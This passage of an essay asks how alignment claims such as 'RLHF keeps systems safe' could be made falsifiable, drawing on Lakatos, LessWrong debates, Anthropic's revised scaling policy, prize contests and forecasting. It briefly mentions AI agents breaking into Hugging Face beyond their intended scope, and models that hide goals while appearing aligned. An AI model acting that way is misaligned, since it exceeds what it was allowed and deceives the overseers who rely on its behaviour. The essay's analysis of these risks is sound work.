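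In Lakatos's account, a research programme has a "hard core" of claims that its members refuse to give up, such as Newton's laws of motion and gravity, and a "protective belt" of further assumptions that they adjust when a prediction fails. Lakatos imagined an astronomer who never gives up Newton's laws, even when a planet strays from the path they predict. The astronomer first supposes that an unknown planet is pulling on it. When no telescope finds the unknown planet, he supposes that a cloud of dust hides it. When a satellite finds no dust, he blames a magnetic field for disturbing the instruments.

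Real astronomers did this with opposite results. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, they worked out where an unseen planet would have to be, and in 1846 they found Neptune. When Mercury strayed, they looked for a planet they called Vulcan, which does not exist. Einstein's theory of gravity eventually explained Mercury's orbit. In both cases it was sensible to doubt the belt (the assumption that all the relevant planets were known) before the core (Newton's theory of gravity), but in Mercury's case the core was wrong.

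Suppose that a prediction follows from a core claim and three further assumptions, and that it fails if any of the four is false. The core has an 80% probability and each assumption has 90%, all independent of one another. If the prediction fails, the probability of the core drops only to 52%, because a false assumption could easily explain the failure. If researchers had checked the assumptions beforehand and raised each to 99%, the same failure would lower the core to about 11%. The best way to make a failure condition matter is therefore to first test the assumptions most likely to be blamed for a failure. In the RLHF test, the team could check the raters' attention, the answer key and the training code before it sees the score.

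Lakatos called a research programme "progressive" if its adjustments led to new predictions, some of which came true, and "degenerating" if they only explained failures afterwards. Positing an unseen planet beyond Uranus was a good adjustment because astronomers could use it to work out where to point a telescope. Similarly, a proponent who blames a bad RLHF result on tired raters should expect a better score from rested ones, and should say how much better.

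Paul Feyerabend objected that Lakatos's standard has no time limit. A degenerating programme might always recover, so its members never have to abandon it. That may be tolerable for a philosopher of science, but a proponent who wants others to rely on a claim can set a limit, for instance by promising to give up the method after two failed repairs or at the end of 2027, whichever comes first.

### When will RLHF break down?

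Critics often charge that the case for AI doom is unfalsifiable. The alignment researcher Alex Turner made a more specific complaint in a GPT-4-era discussion on the forum LessWrong. Another participant had said that AI would look great until it "explodes". Turner answered that a theory gains and loses credit on all its relevant predictions, and that a theory is weaker if it allows anything to happen before the catastrophe.

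Turner listed common pessimistic ideas and what he thought they implied about present systems. If specifying human goals is laborious and fragile, developers should have struggled to make GPT-4 helpful. If it is very hard to get a system to reason well about itself, constitutional AI should have gone badly, because in that method a model judges possible training examples against written principles. Turner thought both had worked well. He admitted that the pessimistic ideas implied only that failure was more likely, not that it was certain. His own view, that a model's alignment comes mostly from its training data and that the reward model need not be very good, had predicted the results better.

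The participant who expected things to look great replied that both theories made the same predictions for the near future, so near-term evidence would favor neither. Evidence that could distinguish them would come later, when everyone might be dead, but if people were still alive in 20 or 30 years, that would count against the pessimistic theory. This commits the participant to a test, but the result would come too late to use, and if the theory is right, nobody will be alive to confirm it. The claim that both theories predict the same near future is easier to examine. Turner denied it, and the two could have settled the point by each writing down ten predictions for the next year.

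A different participant made the demand more precise by asking when RLHF would break down. In 2019 they thought that reaching GPT-4's level of good behaviour might take much new research, and they were surprised that plain RLHF with a careful supervisor was roughly enough. The breaking point matters a great deal. If RLHF fails below human ability, people will need another method very soon, but if it holds somewhat above that level, they could build trustworthy systems there and use them to help align the next ones. So anyone who learns nothing from RLHF's success so far must either think the breaking point unimportant or have known in advance where it was. The questioner asked those people for a prediction that could be checked in two to ten years, and said that "at superintelligence" would be a disappointing answer.

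That answer would reveal which version of the RLHF claim someone holds, since anyone who gives it denies that RLHF alone will keep systems safe once they are far more capable than people. But it would not provide a test. It applies to no system that exists or will exist before superintelligence, so nothing observed until then could count for or against their view.

The questioner got a better reply. Its author expected RLHF to fail for systems that are highly agentic (able to pursue goals over many steps), highly aware of their own situation, and opaque (people cannot see how they reach their decisions). GPT-4 was opaque, not very agentic, and perhaps moderately aware of its situation, so its good behaviour was no surprise. The author added that the failure would not look like a chatbot making embarrassing mistakes by following instructions too literally, because a system that capable would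 not make such stupid mistakes.

This commits the author to accepting that the prediction would be wrong if developers trained a system with all three properties by RLHF and it stayed aligned, and that a clumsy chatbot is not evidence for the prediction. But the reply gives no threshold for any of the properties. OpenAI's agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 were certainly more agentic than GPT-4, but it is unclear whether they count as opaque, since one of them wrote in its messages that the break-in was outside the intended scope. A defender could call them opaque or not, depending on which answer helped. The remark about what failure will not look like raises another problem, because a misaligned system could pass for an aligned one. The author would need to name a test that could distinguish the two.

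Another participant rejected Turner's demand altogether, arguing that a chess game cannot refute a theory of good moves in Go. The classic worries about alignment concern the world after artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems about as capable as people in every area, so uninformed claims about earlier systems should not count against a theory of those worries. The participant accepted that correct predictions about present systems should not count in the theory's favour either. On this view, critics should judge the theory by the strength of its arguments, and if these look weak, they will stay weak at least until AGI arrives.

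This scope reply is consistent, but anyone who makes it can no longer cite a lying chatbot or a misbehaving agent as evidence for the theory, and has no failure condition that anyone can observe before AGI. Whether they are entitled to the reply depends on the premise. If the danger comes from systems that can outwit their overseers, then systems that cannot are a poor test of it. But some pessimistic arguments rest on general claims about what training does, such as the claim that it tends to produce a single, unified goal because that is the simplest solution. Turner answered that anyone who knows enough about training to say this of unknown future systems should be able to say something about present ones, and he seems right. A pessimist can therefore use the scope reply for one premise and still need to make predictions for another.

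The reply that a problem was never the hard part is also more convincing from someone who made it early. The participant who asked about RLHF recalled a 2019 blog post on household robots. In its example, a robot told to clean a room might break a vase because nobody had told it not to. The participant expected that if a robot now cleaned the room without breaking anything, many people would say this was never the hard part. Some of them had said so at the time. Another participant cited an old comment warning that a method for protecting vases might work for cleaning robots and fail for superintelligence.

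Such positions are hard to reconstruct afterwards, even for someone honest. One researcher in the discussion warned against reading too much into old conference papers, because authors could not always state their real motives. He had heard of a reviewer who rejected technically solid work only because its motivation was AGI safety. Another researcher, who had written about alignment since 2014, said his archive showed that he had always expected models to understand what people disapprove of. He also conceded that reinforcement learning over long tasks had mattered less than he expected. But a prediction without a date can seem wrong and later seem right, and someone later asked him whether he had conceded too much, given the arrival of reasoning models, which developers train with much more reinforcement learning.

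### Two theories of consciousness on trial

Neuroscientists have gone further than alignment researchers in agreeing beforehand on what would count as failure. In 2025, the Cogitate Consortium published a test of two theories of consciousness in *Nature*. The test was an adversarial collaboration, a study that people who disagree design together. Global neuronal workspace theory holds that a person becomes conscious of something when a network that includes the front of the brain broadcasts it widely. Integrated information theory identifies consciousness with a certain kind of causal integration, which its supporters expect to find mainly at the back of the brain.

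Supporters of both theories worked out the predictions with researchers committed to neither, who then collected the data. They registered the predictions publicly before the analysis. The study had 256 participants, who looked at faces, objects, letters and meaningless letter-like shapes, each for half a second, one second or one and a half seconds. The team measured brain activity with magnetic resonance imaging, with magnetic sensors outside the head, and with electrodes that surgeons had already implanted in epilepsy patients. There were three main questions:

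| Question | Integrated information theory | Global neuronal workspace theory |
|---|---|---|
| Where can researchers read off what a person sees? | At the back of the brain. This held. | Also in the prefrontal cortex. This held for the kind of object, but not for details such as which way a face was turned. |
| How does activity follow the length of the experience? | It lasts at the back as long as the image does. This held. | It surges when the image appears and again when it vanishes. The second surge was mostly missing. |
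| Which areas synchronise? | Areas at the back, for as long as the image lasts. The team did not find this. | Frontal and visual areas, briefly. The team found some evidence for this. |

Each theory failed at least one prediction that its supporters had accepted, but neither group abandoned its theory. Defenders of integrated information theory stressed the predictions that had held and suggested that the recordings were too sparse to pick up the missing synchrony. Defenders of the workspace theory suggested that participants may not have paid attention when the images vanished. Both explanations adjust the protective belt of auxiliary assumptions, and they could be good adjustments because they can be tested. If they are right, denser electrodes should reveal the synchrony, and a task that makes people attend to the disappearance should produce the second surge.

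In 2023, after the team had announced its first results, more than a hundred researchers signed a letter calling integrated information theory pseudoscience, partly because the predictions tested had little to do with the theory's core. If they were right, neither the successes nor the failure was much evidence about the theory. The collaboration had defined with unusual care what would count as a failed prediction, but not what a failure would imply for the theory. An alignment version of the exercise should have proponents write down both.

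### A project that its leaders declared a failure

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, has long argued that alignment is extremely hard. In 2017 it began a new research push to find foundations for AI that people could understand better than today's neural networks, and it kept most of the results private. Malo Bourgon, who helped run MIRI, wrote in *2020 Updates and Strategy* (December 2020) that this push had largely failed, in the sense that neither Eliezer Yudkowsky nor Nate Soares, MIRI's two leading thinkers, had enough hope in it to keep it as the main effort.

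Few research groups say this so plainly, and doing so can't have helped MIRI raise money. MIRI also specified what had failed: it gave up its main project but continued other work and kept its thesis that alignment is hard. If anything, the failure fitted that thesis. This makes the result hard for outsiders to interpret, because success would have supported MIRI's methods, while failure seemed to support its pessimism. The failure is evidence for pessimism only to the extent that a competent team would probably have succeeded if alignment were easier. Since the research was private, outsiders could not judge whether the problem, the approach or the team was to blame.

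MIRI's failure condition was the loss of two people's confidence, and it announced this condition only after it had been met. Google DeepMind's interpretability team also gave up a favoured method after poor results in 2025, but it published the experiments, so others could debate what the results meant.

### A conjecture that a proof could refute

Some alignment claims are mathematical, and a counterexample can disprove them. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on theory, wants to explain the behaviour of neural networks well enough to notice when a model does something for an unusual reason. Its approach assumes that striking behaviour always has an explanation. The mathematician Timothy Gowers had suggested something similar about mathematics, that an apparently outrageous coincidence usually has a reason. Eric Neyman stated a precise version of ARC's assumption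 in *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025).

The conjecture is about reversible circuits, which are computations that can be run backwards. Take a circuit that turns a string of 3n zeros and ones into another string of the same length. There are 2^(2n) inputs that end in n zeros. If the circuit scrambles its inputs as if at random, each of them has a probability of 2^(−n) of producing an output that also ends in n zeros, so the expected number that do is

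2^(2n) × 2^(−n) = 2^n

For n = 10, that is about a thousand. The probability that none do is roughly e^(−1024), or one in 10^444, so a circuit for which none do would be an outrageous coincidence unless something in its structure explained it.

The conjecture is that a single fast checking procedure exists with two properties. Whenever a circuit has this strange feature, some reasonably short explanation makes the checker accept it. For at least 99% of random circuits, no explanation makes the checker accept. The second property rules out a checker that accepts everything.

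The conjecture is either true or false, and ARC cannot defend it by reinterpreting a word, but refuting it would be very hard. If every circuit with the strange feature had a short proof that it has it, the checker could verify those proofs, and the conjecture would be true. A refutation that relies on no unproved assumptions would therefore have to show that some of these circuits have no short proofs, which would settle whether NP equals coNP, a famous open problem in computer science. A critic could more realistically hope to refute the conjecture by relying on a widely believed but unproved assumption, for example one from cryptography. ARC could say now whether it would accept such a refutation.

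Settling the conjecture would also not settle the larger claim. A proof would show that explanations exist, but not that anyone can find them for a real model. If the conjecture were false, ARC could fall back on the weaker hope that explanations exist for the networks that training produces, which are far from arbitrary circuits. That would be reasonable, provided ARC acknowledged that it had weakened its claim.

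### Using failure conditions to tell the versions apart

The first of the four questions is whether each answer rules out a version. A critic does best on this question by asking about a result that would be compatible with the modest version but not the ambitious one, such as "Would you withdraw anything if the model scored below 70% on problems its raters can't judge?" A proponent who believes only that RLHF makes good chatbots has nothing to withdraw and can comfortably answer no, so one who answers yes has accepted more than the modest version.

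The second question concerns words that fit both versions of a claim, such as "highly agentic" and "enough hope". ARC's conjecture has no such words, but "the approach assumes it" fits both versions, because ARC could assume the conjecture for every circuit or only for the ones that matter.

The third question, who made the predictions, explains much of the friction on LessWrong. Turner derived the predictions about GPT-4 on the pessimists' behalf, which left them able to reply that they had never made those predictions. In the consciousness study, the theorists themselves had accepted the predictions, and the later dispute was about how much the failed predictions mattered.

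Turner's evidence on the fourth question, about the dated record, varies in quality. He said he correctly predicted, in a private conversation, that researchers could steer a model by adding a chosen direction to its internal activity, and that the other person expected the opposite. Readers have only his word for this. A bet on further experiments, which he offered in the same discussion, would have left a better record.

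## Written statements of what would change one's mind

A mind-change statement is a person's written record of which observations would move their belief, in which direction and how far. A complete one also gives the person's current belief, a date, and what they would do after changing their mind. With invented numbers, an optimist about RLHF might write:

> I put 60% on the ambitious version, that RLHF alone will keep systems safe when they are more capable than people. Suppose someone tests a model by the end of 2027 on problems its raters cannot judge. If at least 95% of the answers the raters approve are correct, I will go up to 80%. If not, I will go down to 40% and stop telling regulators that RLHF is enough.

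A mind-change statement describes how far a result would shift a person's confidence, whereas a failure condition for a claim or project is either met or not. Two members of a team can accept the same failure condition for their project and still differ in how much a bad result would lower their confidence. A person can also describe a partial shift without knowing what would change their mind completely. Mitchell's partisan could not say what would finally end his trust in the stranger, but he could have said whether seeing the stranger in police uniform would lower it from 90% to 80%, or to 40%.

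The promised action matters because other people can check whether the optimist still tells regulators that RLHF is enough, even though they can't observe a drop in the optimist's confidence from 60% to 40%.

### The consistency check

Suppose the optimist names only evidence that would raise their confidence. They say that a pass would take them from 60% to 80%, but that a miss would leave them at 60% because the test is hard. This position is usually incoherent, even though it sounds reasonable.

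Call the ambitious version H and a pass E. If H is true, it is true either together with E or without it:

P(H) = P(H and E) + P(H and not E)

The probability that two things are both true is the probability of one multiplied by the probability of the other given the first. So

P(H) = P(E) × P(H | E) + P(not E) × P(H | not E)

A person's belief today must equal the average of the beliefs they expect to hold after the test, weighted by how likely they think each result is. If the optimist thinks a pass is 50% likely, and would be at 80% after a pass and 60% after a miss, the average is 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 60% = 70%, which is inconsistent with believing 60% now. To keep both the 60% now and the 80% after a pass, the optimist has to fall to 40% after a miss.

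How far they must fall depends on how likely they thought a pass was:

| Probability of a pass | Belief after a pass | Belief after a miss |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80% | 59% |
| 20% | 80% | 55% |
| 50% | 80% | 40% |
| 75% | 80% | 0% |

A proponent who names a very unlikely result can therefore keep almost the same level of belief when it fails to appear. This is coherent, but the statement then gives little information about what would lower their belief, so a critic should always ask how likely they think the result is. The last row shows the opposite mistake, in which someone is confident of a pass but also expects a pass to persuade them a lot. They cannot hold both views unless a miss would drastically lower their belief in the claim.

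The same arithmetic applies to pessimists. Suppose a pessimist puts 60% on the claim that present methods will fail to control more capable systems, and would go up to 65% after a serious incident in the next year. If they think such an incident is 80% likely, they must go down to 40% after a year without one. A pessimist who raises the figure a little after every incident but never lowers it after a quiet year makes the same mistake as the optimist.

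"Not E" has to mean that somebody ran the test and the model missed the target. If nobody runs it, the optimist has learned little and can stay near 60%.

The size of a promised change in confidence also shows how strongly the person thinks the observation distinguishes H from its alternatives. Moving from 60% to 80% raises the odds from 1.5 to 4, so the person must think the observation is about 2.7 times as likely if H is true as if it is false. That is plausible for the test on hard problems. But a survey showing that chatbot users are satisfied is about equally likely whether or not H is true. If the optimist promised the same jump after such a survey, the original 60% may have been confidence in a claim about chatbots rather than in H.

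The check can't show that a person's numbers are sensible, because someone can be coherent and still be badly wrong about how likely the model is to pass.

### Why memory is a poor record

The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected forecasts from experts on politics and economics and later compared them with events. Collins reports in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that many of the experts claimed to have given higher probabilities to what happened than they had. Misremembering of this kind makes it hard to persuade people that they were wrong.

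People can badly misremember their own forecasts. In 1988 Tetlock asked experts how likely the Communist Party was to lose its monopoly on power in the Soviet Union within five years. After the Soviet Union collapsed, he asked them to recall their answers. *Superforecasting* (2015), by Tetlock and Dan Gardner, reports that the figures they remembered were on average 31 percentage points too high. One expert who had said 20% remembered saying 70%. An alignment researcher who tries to recall in 2028 what they expected of RLHF in 2026 may do no better.

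Writing a belief down corrects a person's memory of it but doesn't ensure that they change their mind. Tetlock used experts' earlier answers to calculate how far Bayes' theorem required them to move after a surprise. He divided them into "hedgehogs", who explain most things with one big idea, and "foxes", who draw on many. According to Collins's review of the book, surprised foxes moved about 59% of the required distance and hedgehogs about 19%. If the optimist had promised to drop from 60% to 40%, a typical fox would stop at about 48% and a typical hedgehog at about 56%. Tetlock also recorded the experts' excuses, some of which alignment proponents use too.

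These experts forecast political events, so the percentages may not apply to alignment researchers. They are still a good reason to write down the size of a change as well as its direction, because a hedgehog whose confidence falls from 60% to 56% can truthfully say that the evidence lowered it.

### Paying people to change a funder's mind

In 2022 the Future Fund, a charitable fund financed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, offered large prizes to anyone who could change its beliefs about AI. It planned to spend hundreds of millions of dollars partly on the strength of those beliefs and thought outsiders had not examined them enough. Nick Beckstead, who announced the competition, published his own probabilities and the changes that would trigger a payment:

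| Claim | Beckstead's probability | $500,000 for moving it to | $1.5 million for moving it |
|---|---|---|---|
| If AGI arrives by 2070, loss of control over it will cause human extinction or drastically limit humanity's future | 15% | 7% or 35% | below 3% or above 75% |
| AGI will arrive by 2043 | 20% | 10% or 45% | below 3% or above 75% |
| AGI will arrive by 2100 | 60% | 30% | no such prize |

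Beckstead called these fair betting odds, meaning that he would be roughly indifferent between the two sides of a bet at those odds. He also strongly suspected that the fund was wrong in some important way. AI might be a sideshow or deserve even more attention, or the fund might be working on the wrong parts of the problem. He could coherently keep a probability of 15% while expecting to be wrong, provided the possible upward and downward corrections balanced when weighted by their likelihood. If the only changes he thought possible were a rise of 20 points to 35% and a fall of 8 points to 7%, he should have thought the fall two and a half times as likely.

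The announcement gave the fund's current belief, the sizes and directions of change, and a closing date of 23 December, but it hardly described what observation would change that belief. Asked what could substantially alter the fund's views, Beckstead answered, "We don't know." He said he might find it persuasive if a group of relevant technical experts reached quite different conclusions and explained them, especially if they were comfortable with probabilities. His answer was honest, but contestants still had to guess what sort of evidence would persuade the fund.

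The fund also judged whether its own mind had changed, and admitting a change would cost it at least half a million dollars. Beckstead understood why contestants might distrust a judge that had already spent tens of millions on the subject, so he planned a second panel, made up of superforecasters, people with exceptional records on short-term forecasts. If they thought an entry deserved one of the largest prizes and the fund disagreed, they could recommend it for a payment of at least $200,000.

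Nobody found out whether the scheme would work, because FTX filed for bankruptcy that November and the Future Fund's team resigned. Beckstead added a note that the fund was very unlikely to pay the prizes.

Open Philanthropy, another large funder of AI safety work, ran a smaller successor contest in 2023 with $225,000 in prizes. It asked about the probability of AGI by 2043 and of an existential catastrophe from loss of control. It paid for essays that influenced its views and did not tie the prizes to thresholds. Schukraft reported in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* that it received 135 entries and chose six winners. One of the two first prizes went to an argument that financial markets did not expect powerful AI within 30 years. Another winning essay argued that models are less than 1% likely by default to become deceptively aligned, meaning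 that they behave well in training while hiding other goals.

Several winners challenged the funder's worries, but their prizes don't show that they changed anyone's mind. The judges did not endorse every conclusion, and sometimes liked an entry because it argued clearly for a view they rejected. Schukraft gave no new probabilities, but he announced a separate $75,000 award to the Forecasting Research Institute for a tournament on existential risk, which he called the best recent challenge to the funder's view of AI. A reader can't tell whether that challenge moved the funder's estimate from, say, 15% to 14% or to 5%. The Future Fund's thresholds would at least have shown whether the estimate had changed a lot.

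### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels, with stricter levels for models that could do more damage. The policy committed Anthropic to stop training more capable models or delay their release if the company could build them faster than it could put the matching safeguards in place.

This pledge was a promise to act, so the formula for beliefs does not apply to it. Somebody can keep or break such a promise whether or not their beliefs about the danger change. The pledge also had an escape clause, which Williams and Freund trace in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version widened this to cover any rival that was passing one of Anthropic's thresholds without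 equivalent safeguards.

Anthropic dropped the pledge in version 3.0, on 24 February 2026. It kept the safeguards it already had and moved many of the stricter ones into a list of recommendations for the whole industry. It also promised regular reports on the risks of its models and a public "roadmap" of safety goals, which it called nonbinding.

Anthropic gave three reasons. First, its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high. Second, governments had moved slowly and now cared more about competitiveness. Third, a company acting alone might be unable to meet the highest requirements, such as protecting a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) from the most capable state hackers. Anthropic's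 chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME, as quoted by Futurism, that stopping "wouldn't actually help anyone" while competitors were "blazing ahead".

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting, added another reason in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). Declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds would have forced a very costly pause, so he felt enormous pressure to conclude that models had not crossed it. He did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements so far. This pressure is a general problem with attaching consequences to a change of mind. The Future Fund would have had to pay if it admitted that its beliefs had moved, and Anthropic would have lost far more by admitting that a model was dangerous. A large penalty makes a statement more credible when it is written, but it also gives the writer a reason to misread the evidence later. One remedy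 is to have an outsider judge the evidence. Version 3.0 requires outside review of the risk reports only in narrow circumstances, though Anthropic says it is already running trials.

Few of the critics wanted Anthropic to pause just because it had promised to. Oliver Habryka, whom Mowshowitz quotes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thought the old policy was unworkable and agreed with abandoning it, but still wanted to hold the company accountable for breaking its promise. He said Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh accused Anthropic and its staff of using the commitments to dismiss critics, recruit people worried about safety, and argue for voluntary measures when governments were more open to regulation. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, disputed parts of this but conceded that he and others had presented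 the commitments as much more ironclad than they now looked.

The pledge had an ambitious version, that Anthropic would pause whatever its competitors did, and a modest version, that it would pause unless it decided to change the policy. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, had once told a critic that the conditions for a pause were very clear and that the critic evidently hadn't read the policy. In the comments on Karnofsky's post, he said he had meant only that the policy's lines were clear, not that Anthropic would never move them. Habryka replied that nobody has committed to pausing under a condition if they can change the commitment at any time.

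Part of this looks like a retreat from the ambitious version, and part comes from different people holding different versions. Habryka exempted Karnofsky, who had written about escape clauses from the start and never relied on voluntary pauses. A critic in 2023 could have separated the two versions by asking, "If your competitors don't pause and no law requires them to, will you pause or rewrite the policy?"

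Williams and Freund reacted badly to the change at first and then warmed to it. They had already thought a pause was unlikely, and they preferred an honest revision to a commitment that Anthropic would not keep. They still worried that other companies would weaken their own policies without adding transparency in return. They also pointed out that a pause would have been a credible signal of danger, while a report that finds a high risk but defends releasing the model anyway is not.

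The change is weak evidence about whether Anthropic became more optimistic about alignment. Anthropic still recommends strong safeguards for the industry, but it had stopped expecting governments or competitors to follow its lead. In 2023 it could have published a statement of what would change its mind about that, for instance that it would reconsider its pledge to pause alone if no government required similar safeguards by 2026. People who took jobs at Anthropic because of the pledge would then have known what it depended on.

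### What individuals put in writing

Hubinger came fairly close to acting on such a statement. In the same comments, he said he had always been clear that the case for these policies depended heavily on governments turning them into regulation. Because that now looked extremely unlikely, he told readers to lower their confidence in the case. He had said in advance what would weaken the case, and he became less confident when it happened. But he hadn't said how much he would change his mind or by when, so it is hard to say whether he did so far enough or soon enough.

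In April 2026, Mowshowitz wrote that he expected Anthropic to go ahead with its models almost regardless of the risk. He promised to say publicly that he had been wrong if it ever paused for an extended period in a way that was "importantly costly", and he asked readers to remind him if he forgot. This is a good statement for a pessimist because it names an observation that would count against his view and an action that anyone could check. But he didn't say how long or how costly the pause had to be. If Anthropic stopped some of its training for three weeks, he and his readers could disagree about whether that counted. He also gave no date by which the absence of a pause would confirm his view.

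Karnofsky has a private document on when he thinks Anthropic should pause alone. He declined to turn it into a commitment because whether to pause depends on politics and on who would find the evidence convincing, and he doubted that he could specify those conditions well. That is a good reason not to promise a pause but a weaker one for keeping the document private, since he could describe what would change his mind without binding the company. He has said he may adapt it for the public.

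Another participant conceded that a critic's view of these policies had "aged better than mine" and planned to explain why. Such admissions are rare enough to deserve credit. Readers can't judge whether this one came late without knowing what the participant had earlier said would count against their view.

### How far a mind-change statement identifies a version

If proponents state their belief in the ambitious version as a probability, any answer they give rules something out. Someone who gives it 60% cannot keep asserting it as fact, and someone who gives it 5% has more or less accepted that only the modest version is true. A person who says only that bad results would make them "less confident in RLHF" could still defend either version.

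Statements that use numbers are also less likely to fit both versions of a claim. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Anthropic's policy as saying that the safety levels "implicitly" required a pause, which left room for different readings of the pledge. Habryka and Hubinger even understood the word "commit" differently.

Mind-change statements should make it clear whose view is being given, because each one belongs to a single person. Beckstead noted that the prize probabilities were his own and did not necessarily represent the views of his team or its funders. By contrast, Anthropic employees described in their own words a policy that only the company could change, and their assurances did not bind the company.

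Most of these statements, though not Karnofsky's document, left a dated public record. Habryka could therefore quote Hubinger's old comment exactly instead of relying on memory. The two still disagreed about what commitment it contained, because it included the conditions for a pause but not those for changing the policy.

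## Forecasts and bets

A forecast is an estimate of how likely an event is to happen by a certain date. It requires less of a proponent than a mind-change statement does, because the proponent only has to give a number, which others can later compare with what happened.

### From a vague claim to a checkable one

The forecast "AI will soon be brilliant at mathematics" is too vague to score. Someone first has to specify the event, the date, the source of information, the judge, and how to handle borderline cases. Together these are the resolution criterion, the rule for deciding whether the forecast came true.

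In 2021 Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI and Paul Christiano, who founded ARC, gave probabilities that an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The olympiad is a contest for school students, with six problems over two days. Yudkowsky said at least 16% and Christiano said 8%. Christiano later spelled out his criterion on *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a question on the prediction site Manifold, where people trade in play money:

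| Part | Christiano's rule |
|---|---|
| Event | An AI solves enough problems for gold, with no partial credit, in 4.5 hours for each day's problems |
| Date | The 2025 contest, with an AI built before 15 July |
| Source | A credible public announcement |
| Judge | Christiano, who would accept a company's own grading if it looked defensible |
| Borderline cases | If the grading was very uncertain, he would use his own probability that the answers deserved gold |

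He also ruled out several ways of cheating, such as a company running a hundred systems and reporting only the one that won. He doubted that most of these rules would ever matter.

Traders on the Manifold page still argued over whether a model built in 2025 could qualify by solving the 2024 problems, until Christiano said he would count only the 2025 contest. The original exchange had also left the deadline unclear, since Yudkowsky had spoken of the capability existing by the end of 2025, while Christiano meant an AI built before the contest. Christiano thought he would have said 10% if companies had until the end of the year to attempt the 2025 problems.

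A single clause can change how a question resolves. *Will an AI publicly accessible before IMO 2025 get the gold medal* (2025) covered the same contest as Christiano's question but required that some members of the public could use the model. It resolved no, and Christiano's resolved yes.

### The Brier score

The Brier score is the usual way to grade forecasts. For a single forecast it is

(p − o)²

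where p is the probability that the forecaster gave, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecaster's overall score is the average over all their forecasts. Zero is perfect, 1 is the worst possible, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

Suppose an optimist predicts an 80% chance that an RLHF-trained model will pass the test on problems its raters can't judge. The optimist's Brier score is 0.04 if the model passes and 0.64 if it fails.

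Forecasters get the best expected Brier score, where lower is better, by stating the probability they believe. Someone who thinks success is 70% likely can expect 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21 by saying 70%, compared with 0.30 by claiming certainty and 0.25 by saying 50%. So a proponent who talks as if success were assured but has doubts must either state a lower probability or accept a worse score on average.

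Brier scores allow a fair comparison only between people who answered the same questions, because anyone can get an excellent score by forecasting only easy ones. Even then, the questions may be unrelated to the claim in dispute.

### Choosing an event that separates the versions

Most events that people could forecast are about equally likely whether the ambitious version of a claim is true or only the modest one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone thinks the ambitious version of the RLHF claim and modest-only are equally likely, and considers two events:

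| Event by the end of 2027 | Probability if the ambitious version is true | Probability if modest-only is true | Belief in the ambitious version if it happens | Belief if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A leading company still uses RLHF | 0.99 | 0.97 | 50.5% | 25% |
| An RLHF-trained model passes the test on hard problems | 0.80 | 0.20 | 80% | 20% |

The event about company practice will almost certainly happen, and this person will learn almost nothing from it. About 68 independent events like it would all have to happen to change their belief as much as one pass on the hard test. Companies abandoning RLHF would be informative, but the person thinks that is only 2% likely.

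The hard test is useful whichever way it goes. It also reveals something before anyone runs it. If a proponent accepts the 0.80 and 0.20 and gives the ambitious version a probability of a, with the rest on modest-only, their forecast of a pass should be

0.8a + 0.2(1 − a)

Depending on how likely the predicted result is if the claim is true and if it is false, a forecast of 35% can imply that the proponent gives the claim only a 25% probability, however confident they sound in interviews. The critic should therefore ask for those two conditional probabilities before asking for the forecast. Asking about several tests is better than asking about one, because any single test can go wrong for reasons unrelated to the claim. A critic can also assign probabilities to a whole list of predictions, as Stephen Casper did in 2024 with ten predictions about interpretability research.

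### Anthropic's powerful AI by early 2027

Anthropic made a vague forecast in its March 2025 recommendations to the White House science office. The forecast was for "powerful AI", meaning systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, in late 2026 or early 2027. It concerned capability rather than alignment, but it also had a stronger and a weaker version. Anthropic wrote "we expect" in its blog post about the recommendations, but wrote only that such systems "could emerge" that soon in the document it submitted.

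Ryan Greenblatt supplied the missing precision in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, written in late 2025. He inferred from Anthropic's description that powerful AI could do three things:

- carry out AI research and development with virtually no human help;
- do virtually all the remote scientific work of any given company in most relevant fields;
- do the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely.

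If AI systems obviously couldn't do any of these by the start of July 2027, he would call the prediction clearly false. He assumed that Anthropic meant a probability of about 50%, and he put it at about 6%.

July 2027 was a long time to wait, so Greenblatt worked backwards to what Anthropic should expect in 2026. He started from *AI 2027*, a published scenario in which AI systems speed up AI research, and compressed its timeline to about 60% of its length. That gave these markers for engineering work inside an AI company:

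| Date | How much faster AI makes research engineers | Tasks AI usually completes, by the time they take a human engineer |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 1.8 times | A day |
| June 2026 | Almost 3 times | Two weeks |
| September 2026 | About 5 times | Many months |
| December 2026 | AI does virtually all research engineering | Virtually all |

Greenblatt expected December 2026 to look roughly like the March marker. He also wrote that he would raise his 6% to perhaps 15% if something like the June marker came true on time.

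Progress since then seems to have fallen between the two timelines. METR measures the length of the tasks an AI system can complete half the time, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. Greenblatt guessed that the figure for a company's own engineering tasks was about half of METR's. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR reported a figure of at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, evaluated in March. Half of that is at least eight hours, a full working day, so AI appears to have reached the March marker for task length on time, about nine months before Greenblatt expected. The evidence is rough because his conversion was a guess and METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable.

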